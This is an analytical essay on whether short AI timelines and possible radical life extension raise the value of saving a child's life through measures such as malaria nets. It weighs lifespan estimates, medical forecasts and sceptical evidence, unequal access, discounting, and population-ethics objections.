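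Suppose a 40-year-old will die this year without treatment. One treatment cures the disease, giving the person 31 more years on average, and another postpones death by four years. In an ordinary estimate, the second is worth about 13% as much as the first. But if there is an even chance that AI and life-extending treatments both arrive within four years, the four-year treatment gives the person almost a 50% chance of living to see them. The cure gives about a 90% chance if the Metaculus dates are right. The four-year treatment is then worth more than half as much as the cure, so it would be the better purchase at a third of the price.

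If the treatments come ten years after the AI, however, those four years of protection end before there is anything to replace them, and the advantage disappears. HIV therapy is easier to extend, because a donor can pay for another year if progress is slower than forecast. But anyone who starts a patient on it expecting to stop after a year is seriously risking that patient's life.

A one-year net is a different case, because a child who survives the most dangerous year may not need saving again. GiveWell's revised figures put about 45% of a child's malaria risk over the first five years in the first year. A net that protected a newborn for one year instead of two would avert about 60% as many deaths, so at half the delivered price it would be the better buy for that child, even without AI. But two-year nets delivered today would also protect babies born into the same households next year.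 With one-year nets, a charity would have to pay for a second delivery to protect those babies, so it would save money only if the transition made that delivery unnecessary.

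## How long and how good life after the transition might be

The calculations so far used two placeholder figures, 1,000 extra years for everyone who receives radical life extension and a 50% chance that the child receives it. The number of extra years, X, depends on how far medicine can lower death rates and keep them low. The access chance, a, depends partly on whether such medicine would reach a child who needed a $5 mosquito net to survive.

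### Where 1,400 years comes from

Bostrom's figure of 1,400 years is the life expectancy of someone whose annual risk of death always stays at the level of a healthy 20- to 25-year-old in a rich country. He reports that this risk is about 0.05–0.08% and uses 0.07%. When the risk is constant, life expectancy is one divided by the annual risk, and 1 ÷ 0.0007 is roughly 1,400.

People don't live for centuries today because death rates climb steeply with age. Bostrom supposes that rejuvenation medicine would hold everyone's death rate at that of a young adult, so people would be no more likely to die in a given year at 900 than at 22. About 7% would die in the first century and half within 990 years. Life expectancy is very sensitive to the death rate. It is 2,000 years at the low end of Bostrom's range of rates and 1,250 years at the high end, a difference of only three deaths a year per 10,000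 people.

The child in the example lives in a low-income African country, where the risk of dying between the ages of 5 and 24 is about 0.3% a year, using the round death rates from earlier. If that risk stayed constant for life, the child would live only another 333 years on average (1 ÷ 0.003). Most deaths of young adults in rich countries have external causes such as accidents. Young adults in poor countries face more of those dangers, as well as infections and the risks of childbirth. A drug that stopped ageing wouldn't reduce any of these risks.

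If X is 333 and the chance of access is still 0.5, averting the child's death is worth 163 life-years at a 20% risk of catastrophe and 48 at an 80% risk. If X is 1,400, it is worth 590 and 155 life-years respectively. So at the 80% risk, whether averting the death is worth more than the ordinary 60 years can depend on road safety and malaria control in the centuries after the transition.

Bostrom calls his figure conservative, since superintelligence could also prevent many accidents, infections and suicides. But a constant death rate taken from a peaceful country leaves out later wars and disasters. If these added a 0.1% chance of dying each year, the 1,400 years would fall to about 590. The placeholder of 1,000 years corresponds to a total risk of death of 0.1% a year, which is reasonable if ageing stops and the child's country becomes nearly as safe as a rich one is now.

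How long people live would also depend on how old they are when they stop ageing. Coey (2026) estimates that an American aged 70 would live about 50 more years, instead of 15, if their death rate stopped rising. At the African rates, the same change would give a 70-year-old about 17 years instead of 11. To live for centuries, older people would need medicine that makes them young again.

### The case for fast progress

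Dario Amodei's essay *Machines of Loving Grace* is one of the most detailed arguments that AI could transform medicine quickly. Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, guesses that AI equivalent to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" could achieve the next 50 to 100 years of biological progress in five to ten years.

Amodei thinks that more than half of all progress in biology comes from perhaps one major discovery a year, often a new tool for measuring or altering living things. He thinks that much more talent could make these discoveries at least ten times as frequent. The same few researchers tend to make them, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. Many also could have been made earlier. Biologists knew about CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, for about 25 years before anyone realised that it could edit genes. And since many discoveries don't depend on one another,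 AI could pursue them in parallel. But Amodei doubts that a century of progress could fit into one year, because experiments take time and some depend on the results of others.

Amodei also addresses the delay from clinical trials. Most new drugs barely work, so researchers need huge studies to detect the benefit, whereas regulators approved the mRNA vaccines for COVID-19 in nine months. If AI produced drugs with large and obvious effects, he thinks each might take about a year from start to finish.

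Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei extrapolates from the twentieth century, when life expectancy rose from about 40 to about 75. He argues that a compressed twenty-first century would double it again to 150, in a passage quoted in Tom's Guide's *Anthropic CEO says AI will help us live longer and cure disease*. At Davos in January 2025, he suggested that AI might achieve the doubling in five to ten years, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Sees AI-Powered Advances Doubling Human Lifespans*.

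The trend is a weak part of the case. Much of the twentieth-century rise in life expectancy came from preventing deaths in childhood, a gain that a country can make only once. Even if the forecast is right, it falls far short of Bostrom's figure. A child who is 15 at the transition and lives to 150 gets 135 more years, so averting that child's death is worth 84 life-years at a 20% risk of catastrophe and 29 at an 80% risk. Reaching 1,000 years would take further breakthroughs during those 135 years. Amodei hopes for something like this, writing that today's children may "with luck" be able to live as long as they want.

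Other forecasts are about disease. In April 2025 Demis Hassabis said that AI might end all disease within ten years, according to Business Today's *AI could eradicate all disease in just 10 years* (2025). *The AI Breakthrough That Will Change Everything* (Nickson, 2026) describes him as still expecting cures for every disease within a decade, 14 months later. *Anthropic CEO says AI could cure most major diseases within next decade* (Mion, 2026) reports that Amodei predicted in September 2026 that AI could help cure most diseases in five to ten years. That November, before Anthropic sold shares to the public, he gave investors a similar forecast for cancer. Doctors and Karl Lauterbach, a former German health minister, called that timeline impossible, according to *Can AI cure cancer?* (Constantin, 2026). Amodei and Hassabis both know biology well, but they also run companies that profit from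 such hopes.

### The case against

S. Jay Olshansky, a professor of public health, predicted in 1990 that gains in life expectancy would slow down even if medicine advanced faster. He and his colleagues later tested this using death rates from 1990 to 2019 in the United States, Hong Kong and the eight longest-lived countries, as Scientific American reports in *Human Longevity May Have Reached its Upper Limit*. Gains slowed in almost all of these places. Even in Hong Kong, where people live longest, only 12.8% of girls and 4.4% of boys born in 2019 can expect to reach 100.

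Olshansky compares treating diseases to a game of Whac-a-Mole in which the moles appear in greater numbers and at shorter intervals as people age. Because someone cured of one disease is still at risk from others, even a long series of cures might not add many decades to life.

The study uses "radical life extension" to mean life expectancy that keeps rising by about three years a decade, which is much milder than an end to ageing. Olshansky and his colleagues call such gains implausible this century unless someone finds a way to slow ageing itself. The argument about AI depends on the assumption that someone will, so the study's conclusion does not rule out a life of 1,400 years. In *Life expectancy may be reaching upper limits for now*, published by Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, the biologist William Mair says past data show how long a body can last with current medicine but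 "simply cannot tell us" whether a new technology could break that limit.

Supposed limits to longevity have also proved wrong before. *Potential and challenges for sustainable progress in human longevity* (2026) notes that in the 1960s many experts thought medicine could not lower death rates any further, shortly before great advances against heart disease. Life expectancy is still rising in parts of Spain, Italy and Switzerland. So Olshansky's data are good evidence that treating one disease at a time won't produce centuries of life, but only weak evidence about what AI could do to ageing.

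Sceptics of fast cures also object that research takes time however clever the researcher. A drug typically spends seven years in human testing, according to an MIT Technology Review article that Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) summarises, and OpenAI itself gives an average of nearly 7.5. Transformer's *Why AI won't cure cancer anytime soon* (2026) explains why more intelligence might not shorten this by much. DeepMind's AlphaFold could predict the shapes of proteins because biologists had spent decades building a clean database of known shapes. No such database exists for cancer, and much of the missing information is slow to collect. Measuring the contents of a cell kills it, so researchers can't watch the same tumour cell change over time.

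The wait is worst for research on ageing. Jacob Kimmel, who runs the longevity company NewLimit, told Transformer that there is no practical way to measure the lifespans of primates on a large scale. Researchers could save time by finding a biomarker, an early sign in the blood or tissues that reliably predicts a longer life. AI might help find one, but researchers would need data from human trials to confirm that it works, and those trials still run at the old pace. Amodei agrees that researchers developing drugs against ageing need a quicker way to learn from each attempt, and hopes that better animal and cell models, or simulations, will provide it.

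These delays give strong reason to doubt that anyone will cure ageing within a decade, but the child doesn't need a cure that soon. Suppose the first effective treatments come 30 years after the transition. The child would be 45 by then, with an 84% chance of surviving that long at the death rates used earlier. A treatment that only froze a 45-year-old's risk of death at 0.8% a year would give them about 125 more years, and one that restored youth would give them more. Evidence that nobody can slow human ageing much would badly weaken the child's case.

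### What trials have found so far

Animal research gives some grounds for optimism about longer lives. Silencing a single gene can nearly double a worm's lifespan, according to *Why We Can Thrive past Seventy‐Five* (2025), and naked mole-rats seem to age very little. But the effects are smaller in animals closer to us. The strongest result that Coey cites from the main American testing programme in mice is a lifespan increase of about 10%, from the drug rapamycin.

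There is much less evidence from humans. In the PEARL trial, published in 2025, healthy older adults took low weekly doses of rapamycin or a placebo for 48 weeks. The trial found no significant effect on abdominal fat, its main measure, although women on the higher dose gained some muscle and reported less pain. It was too short to show whether rapamycin helps people live longer.

A more ambitious approach, cellular reprogramming, makes old cells behave like young ones and has extended the remaining lives of aged animals. In *Self‐Giving and Reflections on Life Extension* (2025), the cancer biologist A. M. Shorrocks and co-authors doubt that this or any other prominent proposal will let people live as long as they like. They argue that interfering with ageing in something as complex as a human body is likely to have serious side effects.

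AI has produced more results in ordinary drug development. In 2025 Insilico Medicine published a trial of rentosertib, a drug for a fatal scarring of the lungs. Insilico had used AI to choose the biological target and design the molecule. After 12 weeks, patients on the highest dose could breathe out about 98 millilitres more air than before, while those on a placebo could breathe out about 20 millilitres less. The trial had only 71 patients, so larger trials will have to confirm the result.

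In August 2026 Moderna and Merck announced that their personalised cancer vaccine had met its main goal in a late-stage melanoma trial. DeepTech's *AI治病，走到哪一步了？* (2026) explains that machine learning helps to design each patient's vaccine. Transformer objects to calling this a discovery by AI, because human trials began before ChatGPT's release and laboratory work had started years earlier. That objection is fair, but it also means the result is little evidence of what today's much stronger models can do.

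Newer systems have produced mostly laboratory results. Also in August, Anthropic reported that Claude had used specialist biology software to design new proteins that bind to several targets. Isomorphic Labs (2026), the drug company that Hassabis runs, raised $5 billion in November and reported positive preclinical results, but it has not yet started a human trial. Newsroom America quotes Pfizer's chief scientific officer, Chris Boshoff, as saying that AI is "creeping into everything" at the company. Pfizer hopes to double the number of promising drugs it can successfully take through late-stage studies.

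As of August 2026, no drug labelled as discovered by AI had reached the market, according to Transformer. The evidence so far makes better treatments for particular diseases look likely, but it tells us almost nothing directly about whether people could live for centuries. Lifespans that long would have to come from AI systems much more capable than those used to discover these drugs.

### Ten to thirty extra years

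*Escape Velocity* (de Grey, 2004) reports that several leading scientists at the time thought medicine could lengthen human life by perhaps 30%. For a child who would otherwise live to 65, that is about 20 extra years, a modest gain compared with living to a thousand. The bioethicist Leon Kass, an opponent of life extension, replied that a modest success often leads to much larger ones, and de Grey agreed with him on that point.

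The child could gain nearly as much without any progress against ageing. People in rich countries already live to about 80 on average, so the transition would add some 15 years just by bringing today's rich-world medicine and safety to the child's country. A gain of 10 to 30 years is therefore the most plausible of the good outcomes. It depends at least as much on delivering known treatments as on discovering new ones.

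In the formula, X is then 60 to 80 years instead of 1,000, because the child already had 50 years left at the transition. If X is 70 and the child has an even chance of benefiting, the child lives an average of 60 years after the transition, provided there is no catastrophe. With a 20% risk of catastrophe, averting the death is worth 58 life-years, slightly less than in a world without AI. If the child is certain to gain the full 30 years, the value rises to 74 life-years at the same risk, but falls to 26 if the risk is 80%. Modest medical progress therefore can't support the claim that saving a life is worth many times the standard estimate.

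An estimate can average over these futures. Suppose that, if there is no catastrophe, the child has a 30% chance of an ordinary lifespan, a 50% chance of 20 extra years and a 20% chance of living another 1,000 years. The average is 15 + 35 + 200, or 250 years. Averting the death is then worth 210 life-years at a 20% risk of catastrophe and 60 at an 80% risk. The least likely of the three futures contributes four-fifths of the average, so its probability is the most important thing to estimate, and whether the middle case adds 10 years or 30 makes little difference.

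### Whether the treatment reaches the child

New medicines have often reached poor countries late. From 1996, combination drug therapy turned HIV from a fatal infection into a manageable one in rich countries. The drugs cost more than $10,000 a year until 2001, when the Indian company Cipla offered a generic version for about $350. Even so, the World Health Organization estimated that only about 100,000 people in sub-Saharan Africa were receiving treatment at the end of 2003, roughly 2% of those who needed it. Treatment didn't reach half of the people with HIV in the region until well into the 2010s.

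The delay was shorter for COVID-19 vaccines, which Amodei cites as an example of rapid approval, but they still reached poorer countries slowly. A year after rich countries began vaccinating, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose.

A delay in treating ageing would be less deadly than the delay in treating HIV, at least for the young. Someone with advanced HIV could die within a year or two without the drugs, but a 15-year-old who had to wait 20 years for an anti-ageing treatment would have about a 92% chance of surviving the wait. So the child's chance of getting the treatment depends less on how soon it arrives than on whether it ever becomes affordable.

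It is hard to predict how long and how well people would live after the transition. Amodei gives income per person as about $2,000 a year in sub-Saharan Africa and $75,000 in the United States. A $7,500 treatment would therefore cost an average American a tenth of a year's income, and an average person in sub-Saharan Africa nearly four years' income. Coey expects radical life extension to be expensive, at least at first. A pill that factories could copy cheaply would spread more easily than a treatment that needed specialist clinics and repeated visits for centuries. Amodei is optimistic about getting AI's medical advances to poor countries quickly, and points out that medicines generally come into use once they exist. He is less confident about economic growth there, and names corruption, weak institutions and distrust of treatments among the obstacles.

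The table shows how the value of saving the child, in life-years, changes with the access chance. It uses the modest gain (X = 70), an end to ageing at the death rates of a poor country (X = 333) and the earlier placeholder (X = 1,000). The first number in each cell is for a 20% risk of catastrophe and the second for an 80% risk.

| Access chance | X = 70 | X = 333 | X = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
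| 0.1 | 52 / 20 | 73 / 26 | 126 / 39 |
| 0.5 | 58 / 22 | 163 / 48 | 430 / 115 |
| 0.9 | 64 / 24 | 254 / 71 | 734 / 191 |

For a to be 0.9, the treatment must be about 95% likely to exist in the child's lifetime and, if it exists, about 95% likely to reach the child. Chances of 20% and 50% give 0.1. For medicine that ends ageing, the lower figure is easier to defend on present evidence, since no trial has yet slowed ageing in people. Someone confident that superintelligence is coming could reasonably choose a higher figure. The modest gain is probably much more likely, but the first column shows that this makes little difference.

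A national average may also be too optimistic for families that depend on free bed nets. These families tend to be poorer and to live further from clinics than others in the same country, so they may be among the last to get anything new.

### What abundance adds to each year

Counting life-years treats a year in a rich future as worth no more than a year in a poor village now. Robert Hall and Charles Jones explained in *The Value of Life and the Rise in Health Spending* (2007) why wealth should make extra years more valuable. As Coey summarises the argument, each further purchase in a given year adds less to a person's life than the last, so a third car matters less than the first. Extra years don't lose value in the same way, because in each one the person can enjoy everything they can afford.

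GiveWell's moral weights allow a rough estimate of this effect. One unit is the value of doubling a person's consumption for a year, and a year of the child's life was worth about 2.2 units. Suppose each further doubling adds one unit to the value of a year of life. If the child's consumption grew by the ratio of American to African incomes, it would double about 5.2 times, and each year would be worth 7.4 units. The value of one more doubling for a year would then fall from 45% to 14% of the value of an extra year of life, which illustrates Hall and Jones's point.

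On these assumptions, each year after the transition is worth about 3.4 ordinary years. Even if the child lived no longer than usual, averting the death would be worth 146 ordinary years at a 20% risk of catastrophe, or 98 if the child had only an even chance of sharing in the abundance. So the argument for saving lives doesn't rest entirely on a cure for ageing, and someone who finds 1,000-year lifespans implausible could still accept a weaker form of it. At an 80% risk of catastrophe, however, the figures fall to 44 and 32, and this weaker form fails.

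The multiplier of 3.4 may be too high. GiveWell designed its weights for people in poverty, and the fifth doubling of a person's consumption may add less to their life than the first. Some of the increase might also have happened without AI, which would raise the value of the ordinary 60 years too. Health spending also hasn't followed Hall and Jones's theory closely. They suggested that it might be best for Americans to spend over 30% of national income on health by the middle of the century, but the share has risen only from about 16% in 2007 to 18%. Coey's explanation is that people will pay for longer life only if the money buys enough of it, and medicine can't yet offer that.

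### Surviving into a bad future

People could also survive the transition but have worse lives. Amodei sees no strong reason to expect AI to favour democracy or peace, and warns that it could give autocrats much better tools for surveillance and propaganda. He also leaves open how people will support themselves if AI can do every job. People in countries that own little of the AI industry might then have no wage and no claim on the new wealth.

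People can lose their economic importance and still have good lives. Amodei argues that meaning comes mostly from relationships, and that people already enjoy many activities that other people do better. But if nobody needs people as workers or soldiers, they may find it hard to defend their other interests, and their comfort would then depend on the goodwill of whoever controls the AI.

Adding a bad future to the optimistic example, in which averting the child's death is worth 430 life-years, shows how much these futures matter. The probability of catastrophe stays at 20%, and the bad future also has a probability of 20%, which leaves 60% for the remaining outcomes. The table does not include the extra value of abundance.

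| The child's life in the bad future | Value of averting the death |
|---|---|
| 50 more years, each worth half an ordinary year | 330 |
| 50 more years, each worth nothing | 325 |
| 50 more years, each as bad as an ordinary year is good | 315 |
| 1,000 more years, each as bad as an ordinary year is good | 125 |

The first three results are close together because most of the loss comes from the lower chance of a good future. Whether the bad years are poor or miserable changes the total by only 15. In the last row, people also live longer in a terrible future, because of the same medicine that makes a good future so valuable.

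A government that let its people live in misery would have little reason to give them expensive life-extending treatments, and people who were free to refuse treatment could grow old and die at the usual age. Centuries of suffering are therefore likely only if those in power want to keep people alive against their will, or if people keep accepting treatment in the hope that things will improve. Both seem much less likely than poverty or ordinary oppression. But with lives this long, each percentage point of probability moved from the good future to the one with centuries of suffering reduces the value of saving the child by about 15 life-years.

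## How much the extra years should count, and for whom

Every figure so far depends on the assumptions that the child's 900th year counts as much as their 16th and that it matters who lives those years. Someone could accept all the forecasts and still object to either assumption.

### Three ways to count one person's years

Nardo's model offers an alternative to counting every year equally. It adds up all the welfare in a person's life and takes the logarithm, so each doubling of the total is worth the same amount. A child who dies at five has had five years of welfare. Living to 65 would multiply that by 13, which adds about 2.6 (the natural logarithm of 13) to the value of the life. Living to 1,015 would multiply it by 203, which adds about 5.3. The last 950 years are therefore worth only slightly more than the 60 before them.

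Another option is to discount later years, for example by 3% a year. A year of life a decade from now then counts for about 74% of a present year, and one a century from now for about 5%. At that rate, even an endless life is worth only 1 ÷ 0.03, or about 33 present years. An ordinary 60 years is worth about 28, so all the years after that add less than six.

The table applies these rules to the child, assuming a 50% chance of getting the medicine and 1,000 further years for those who get it. The last two columns compare the average value of saving the child with the value of doing so in a world without AI.

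| Rule | 10 years | 60 years | 1,010 years | 20% risk of catastrophe | 80% risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal years | 10 | 60 | 1,010 | 7.2 times | 1.9 times |
| Logarithm | 1.1 | 2.6 | 5.3 | 1.3 times | 0.65 times |
| 3% discount | 8.6 | 28 | 33 | 0.94 times | 0.47 times |

Changing the rule for counting the extra years matters more than raising the risk from 20% to 80%. The break-even risk is about 90% if all years count equally, but falls to 48% with the logarithm and 13% with the discount.

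### Whether later years are worth less

The main reason to count years equally is that a late year is as real as an early one to the person living it. Zerner argues this in the comments on *How much should we value life?*, writing that at age 100,000 he would be "just as conscious and real" as he is at 28. He compares people who ignore their distant future selves to a teenager who only wants to have fun now. He loses confidence in this view at around a trillion years, though he can't explain why he does so there and not at 100,000.

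People seem to value each extra year less the more years they have. Bostrom suggests that most would rather add ten years to a life of 30 years than to a life of 1,390. Fairness is another argument for giving later years less weight. A child who would die at five is about as badly off, over a whole life, as anyone can be. Someone who gives priority to the worst off will care a lot about the child's next few decades and much less about their ninth century of life.

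Either reason supports some kind of diminishing value, but the logarithm of lifetime welfare is a strange way to express it. A good day at 500 is worth a tenth of the same day at 50, even if the person is just as healthy and enjoys it just as much. The score also depends heavily on how long someone has already lived. Saving a one-day-old who would live to 65 scores about 10, four times as much as saving the five-year-old, and the score rises without limit as the baby's age approaches zero. It is implausible that a baby's first hours make that much difference. An estimator who wants diminishing value should choose a gentler curve, or apply it only to the years after a normal lifespan.

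A more extreme position is that years beyond a normal lifespan add nothing. MacLean (2024), in *Longevity*, argues that for most people who reach a reasonable age, living longer will not make their lives more valuable. Bostrom uses the term "full cup" for a similar idea, that dying before about 70 is a misfortune but living far beyond it is no great benefit. If years after 70 add nothing, the child can gain at most 65 years that count. Saving the child is then worth 52 years at a 20% risk of catastrophe and about 20 at an 80% risk, both less than the ordinary 60.

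Bostrom replies that people confuse old age with the illness and loneliness that now come with it. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most a month of their remaining year in exchange for excellent health. The people who made decisions for them underestimated how much they wanted to live. This is good evidence against the view that people have had enough life by 70. It is little evidence about whether they would still want more after 700 years, and nobody has lived long enough to know.

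The case for discounting future years is weaker than its popularity suggests. In a 2023 review for GiveWell, the research organisation Rethink Priorities found that most philosophers who write about the subject reject discounting benefits just because they come later. In a large survey of experts, zero was also the most common answer for this kind of discount rate. Organisations rarely use a rate of zero, but many discount because the future is uncertain rather than because it is later.

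GiveWell discounts income partly because people will probably be richer later, when extra money will do less for them. That reason doesn't apply to years of life, which may be better in a rich world. For health benefits, GiveWell discounts only for uncertainty. The formula already includes the chance that the child dies or a catastrophe occurs, so discounting for those dangers would count them twice. The only remaining reason to discount is pure impatience, and a donor's impatience about their own future is a poor reason to care less about a stranger's. Discounting for impatience also has extreme results, since at 3% a year, one year of life today outweighs about three million years of life five centuries from now.

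However, even a small discount on future years greatly reduces how much the extra years count. At 1% a year, an endless life is worth 100 present years, while an ordinary one is worth 45. With a 20% risk of catastrophe, saving the child is then worth only 1.3 times as much as it would be without AI.

With any sizeable discount, the quality of later life matters more than its length. Suppose the child gets both the medicine and the abundance, so that each later year is worth 3.4 ordinary ones. At a 3% discount and a 20% risk, saving the child is then worth 1.8 times as much as in a world without AI, whereas with the medicine alone it is worth slightly less than in that world. Similarly, Bostrom's model of when to launch superintelligence finds that impatient people should want to wait longer for AI to become safe if it only lengthens life, but should want it sooner if it also makes life much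 better.

### When one guess decides everything

If every extra year counts equally, the value of saving a life can become very large. In a more detailed estimate than the 10,000 expected years mentioned earlier, Zerner gives himself a 60% chance of living to see superintelligence and a 40% chance that it goes well. He then assumes another 100,000 years of life, each worth $500,000. The product is $12 billion, over a thousand times the $10 million he takes as the usual value of a life.

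The first two inputs draw on surveys and expert forecasts. For the third, Zerner considers lifespans from 100 to a trillion years and picks 100,000 "for now". One commenter objected that this figure could easily be wrong by a factor of ten billion, so there was little point in estimating the others carefully. Someone who chose 100 trillion years could justify almost any precaution against dying. Zerner accepted that this might be the crux.

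If all years count equally, a 10% chance of living 100,000 years and a 90% chance of an ordinary life would be worth 168 times the standard estimate for the child. It would be worth 1.3 times the standard estimate with the logarithm, and 1.02 times with a 3% discount.

Placing a huge value on each life matters less to a donor choosing between ways of saving lives than to Zerner, who has to weigh his own life against the convenience of a car. If the donor is comparing bed nets with malaria medicine for children of the same age, the number of centuries each child might live multiplies both benefits equally, so the donor can ignore it. The number does matter when the donor compares saving a life with something else, such as raising incomes.

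The deeper worry is about tiny chances of enormous benefits, which philosophers discuss under the name "fanaticism". A one-in-a-million chance of living a billion years is worth 1,000 expected years. If only expected years matter, a donor should choose that chance over reliably giving someone 60 more years. Someone promoting the long shot can always answer a sceptic by naming a longer lifespan, because the probability the sceptic assigns is unlikely to fall as fast as the number of years rises.

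The logarithm greatly reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it. For a one-in-a-million chance of a longer life to be worth as much as the child's ordinary 60 years, that life would have to last a number of years with more than a million digits. Discounting eliminates the problem, since no lifespan is then worth more than 33 present years, but it gives the future almost no weight.

The argument for saving lives doesn't have to rely on tiny probabilities. In the main example, the child has a 40% chance of a very long life at the lower risk of catastrophe and a 10% chance at the higher one. If the chance of access were only 1%, saving the child would be worth 58 years at the lower risk and 22 at the higher one, so the argument would fail. Raising X to 100,000 could restore it, but that requires an annual risk of death about one-seventieth of a healthy young adult's in a rich country today.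 An estimator can guard against fanaticism by keeping X near 1,000 and not letting a longer lifespan make up for a low chance of getting it.

### What a child loses by dying

Counting years assumes that death is bad because of the life it takes away. In *The elephant in the bednet*, Plant, McGuire and Dupret (2022) compare this account with two others. They wrote it for the Happier Lives Institute, which ranks charities by how much they improve people's wellbeing.

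On the first account, deprivationism, the badness of a death is the person's level of wellbeing multiplied by the years they lose. An infant who would have lived for 1,000 years loses all 1,000, more than anyone older. But death has to start counting as a loss at some point. If that point is birth, the loss jumps from zero just before birth to a whole lifetime just after it. Radical life extension would increase that jump from 60 years to 1,000.

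The philosopher Jeff McMahan avoids the jump with "time-relative interests". The strength of someone's interest in their future depends on how closely their present mind is connected to their future mind, through things like memories, plans and character. *Stacking time relative interests* (2019) explains that an early embryo has no mind to connect with its future, so death does not harm it. A newborn's mind is only slightly connected to its future, so its interest in that future is slight. McMahan's *In Defense of the Time-Relative Interest Account* defends the implication that death is generally a greater misfortune for a young adult than for a newborn.

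Plant and colleagues turn this into a simple model in which the connection starts six months after conception and grows steadily to full strength at 5, 15 or 25. A five-year-old with 65 years left loses all 65 if the connection is complete at five, but the equivalent of only 21 if it is complete at 15, or 12 if it is complete at 25. A newborn who loses 1,000 years loses the equivalent of about 48 if the connection is complete at five, and about 10 if it is complete at 25. In the latter case, losing an ordinary 40 years is worse for a 25-year-old than losing 1,000 years is for the newborn.

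One objection to McMahan's account is that if a foetus has almost no interest in its future, it seems almost harmless for a pregnant woman to take a drug that treats her illness but causes serious birth defects. McMahan has a good answer. The child will survive and later have strong interests that the drug has damaged, whereas a foetus that dies never has those interests.

For the five-year-old, a weak connection lowers the value of ordinary years and extra centuries in the same proportion, so at a 20% risk of catastrophe, saving the child is still worth about seven times as much with AI as without it. The weak connection does change how saving the child compares with saving an adult or raising someone's income.

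The connection might also fade over a very long life. A person of 900 may have little in common with the child they once were, and remember nothing of being that child. If the connection halves every century, an endless life is worth about 144 years to the child now, and an ordinary 60 years is worth 49. At the 20% risk, saving the child is then worth 1.6 times as much as it would be without AI, and at the 80% risk, about half as much. This is equivalent to a discount of about 0.7% a year, but the fading connection is a better justification for it than impatience. The rate would still be hard to choose, since people who stay healthy for centuries might also keep their memories and friendships.

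Epicureans hold that death isn't bad for the person who dies, so an infant who dies loses nothing, whether the missing life is 60 years or 1,000. They ask how something can harm a person who can't experience it, and when the harm could occur if the person no longer exists. They also point out that we don't regret the time before we were born. These points apply however long the missing life would be, so anyone who fully accepts them should reject the argument for saving lives on any AI timeline. But few people fully accept them, and most think that a painless death at five would be terrible for the child as well as for the parents.

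Plant and colleagues estimated how much the choice between these views matters without AI. Their unit is one point of life satisfaction, on a ten-point scale, for one year. If life is worth living at any point above zero on the scale, $1,000 for bed nets produces 90 units under deprivationism, 41 to 56 with time-relative interests and about 7 on the Epicurean account. The time-relative figures are fairly high because the average person who dies of malaria is about 20, so much of the benefit goes to people whose interests are already fully developed. The institute has since updated many of its estimates.

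Their results also depend on the "neutral point", the level of satisfaction at which life is neither good nor bad for the person. A survey of 70 people living in poverty in Ghana and Kenya put it at 0.56, while a small British survey put it at about 2. Plant and colleagues expect people saved by nets to have an average satisfaction of 4.95. If the neutral point were 5, their ordinary years would have slightly negative value, and the case for saving them would depend almost entirely on their lives getting better.

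A higher neutral point therefore weakens the ordinary case for nets but makes AI relatively more important. If satisfaction rises to 8 after a good transition, each later year is worth 1.6 ordinary years with a neutral point of 0, and 4.2 with a neutral point of 4.

### Valuing children by how long they will live

If longer lives count for more, then so does saving a child who can expect to live longer. Life expectancy in 2020 was 82 in Sweden and 63 in Burkina Faso, so counting expected years would make a Swedish child's life about 1.3 times as valuable as that of a child in Burkina Faso. GiveWell worries that this would "double-penalize" children who are already badly off, because they can already expect shorter lives and their lives would also be treated as less worth saving.

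Transformative AI could make this much worse. Suppose a Swedish child had a 90% chance of receiving radical life extension and a Burkinabe child had a 10% chance. At a 20% risk of catastrophe, and using the same ordinary lifespan for both, the formula would give 734 years for the Swedish child and 126 for the Burkinabe child. The gap would grow from 1.3 times to nearly six times. Donors would probably still favour Burkina Faso, because few cheap ways to save a child remain in Sweden. But between two poor countries, the same reasoning would direct money towards whichever had better hospitals or friendlier relations with AI companies.

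Ignoring how many years a person gains isn't a good solution either. GiveWell accepts that a programme that only delays a child's death from age one to age two should count for less than one that restores a normal lifespan. As a compromise, it weights people differently by age but treats everyone of the same age alike, using life expectancy in Kenya as the benchmark. The disability-adjusted life year, the standard measure of lost health, also uses a common lifespan.

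An estimate that includes AI can do the same by assuming that every child whom global health programmes might save has an equal chance of access. The argument can then still affect the choice between saving lives and raising incomes, without treating a child as less worth saving because of where they were born. This approach loses some accuracy about who is likely to live longest, so a donor who cares only about total years won't want to use it.

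GiveWell's current weights would also reduce how much AI raises the value of saving a child's life. They give 60% weight to donors' answers, 10% to staff and 30% to years of life lost. If only the years-of-life part grew in proportion to the child's expected years, an expectancy of 430 years would make averting the death worth 2.9 times the standard figure instead of 7.2. Nobody has asked donors about lives of 1,000 years, and their answers might well be different.

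### Whether someone else could live those years

All of this assumes that it matters whether this particular child lives, which calebp doubted because a future world could easily duplicate people. A commenter on Nardo's post made a similar objection. If people in a good future can create as many happy people as they want, the number who live in it may hardly depend on how many survive until it begins.

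The objection relies on an impersonal view, on which only the total of good lives matters, regardless of who lives them. Nardo answers from a person-affecting view, on which only how things go for people who exist or will exist anyway matters. The philosopher Jan Narveson defended an early version of this view in 1967, arguing that we have a duty to make people happy but not to create happy people.

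Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) contains the best-known challenge to the view that only effects on particular people matter. Suppose a country uses up its natural resources, and this changes who meets whom and when they have children. Two centuries later, everyone is poorer than people would have been if the country had conserved its resources, but none of them would have existed in that case. If their lives are still worth living, using up the resources made none of them worse off. Parfit thought it was bad anyway, so something must matter besides effects on particular people.

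On an impersonal view, replacement can cancel the benefit of the extra centuries and also reduce the value of saving a child below the ordinary estimate. If someone else would completely fill the child's place after a good transition, saving the child adds only the ten years before it, a sixth of the ordinary estimate. Short timelines would then make saving lives much less valuable, even if AI were certain to go well.

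That result depends on replacement being nearly complete. At a 20% risk of catastrophe, saving the child is worth more than 60 years unless new people make up for at least 88% of the life that would be lost. At an 80% risk, the threshold is 52%. A future society that could create people at will might choose not to, or might create a number that doesn't depend on how many people already exist. In either case, the child would add to the population rather than take the place of someone else. Nobody can predict with much confidence which policy such a society would follow.

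Nardo's main reply is that an impersonal view would make it morally neutral to kill 1,000 infants and replace them with equally happy people. Most people find that monstrous. But killing may be wrong for reasons unrelated to the number of good years, such as the infants' rights, so the example doesn't settle whether a donor should prefer saving a life to creating one.

A cleaner test is to compare giving one existing person 800 more years with creating ten people who live for 80 years each. The original version of the forum post *Life Extension versus Replacement* used this comparison. Many people prefer to extend the existing life, though both options add 800 years of life.

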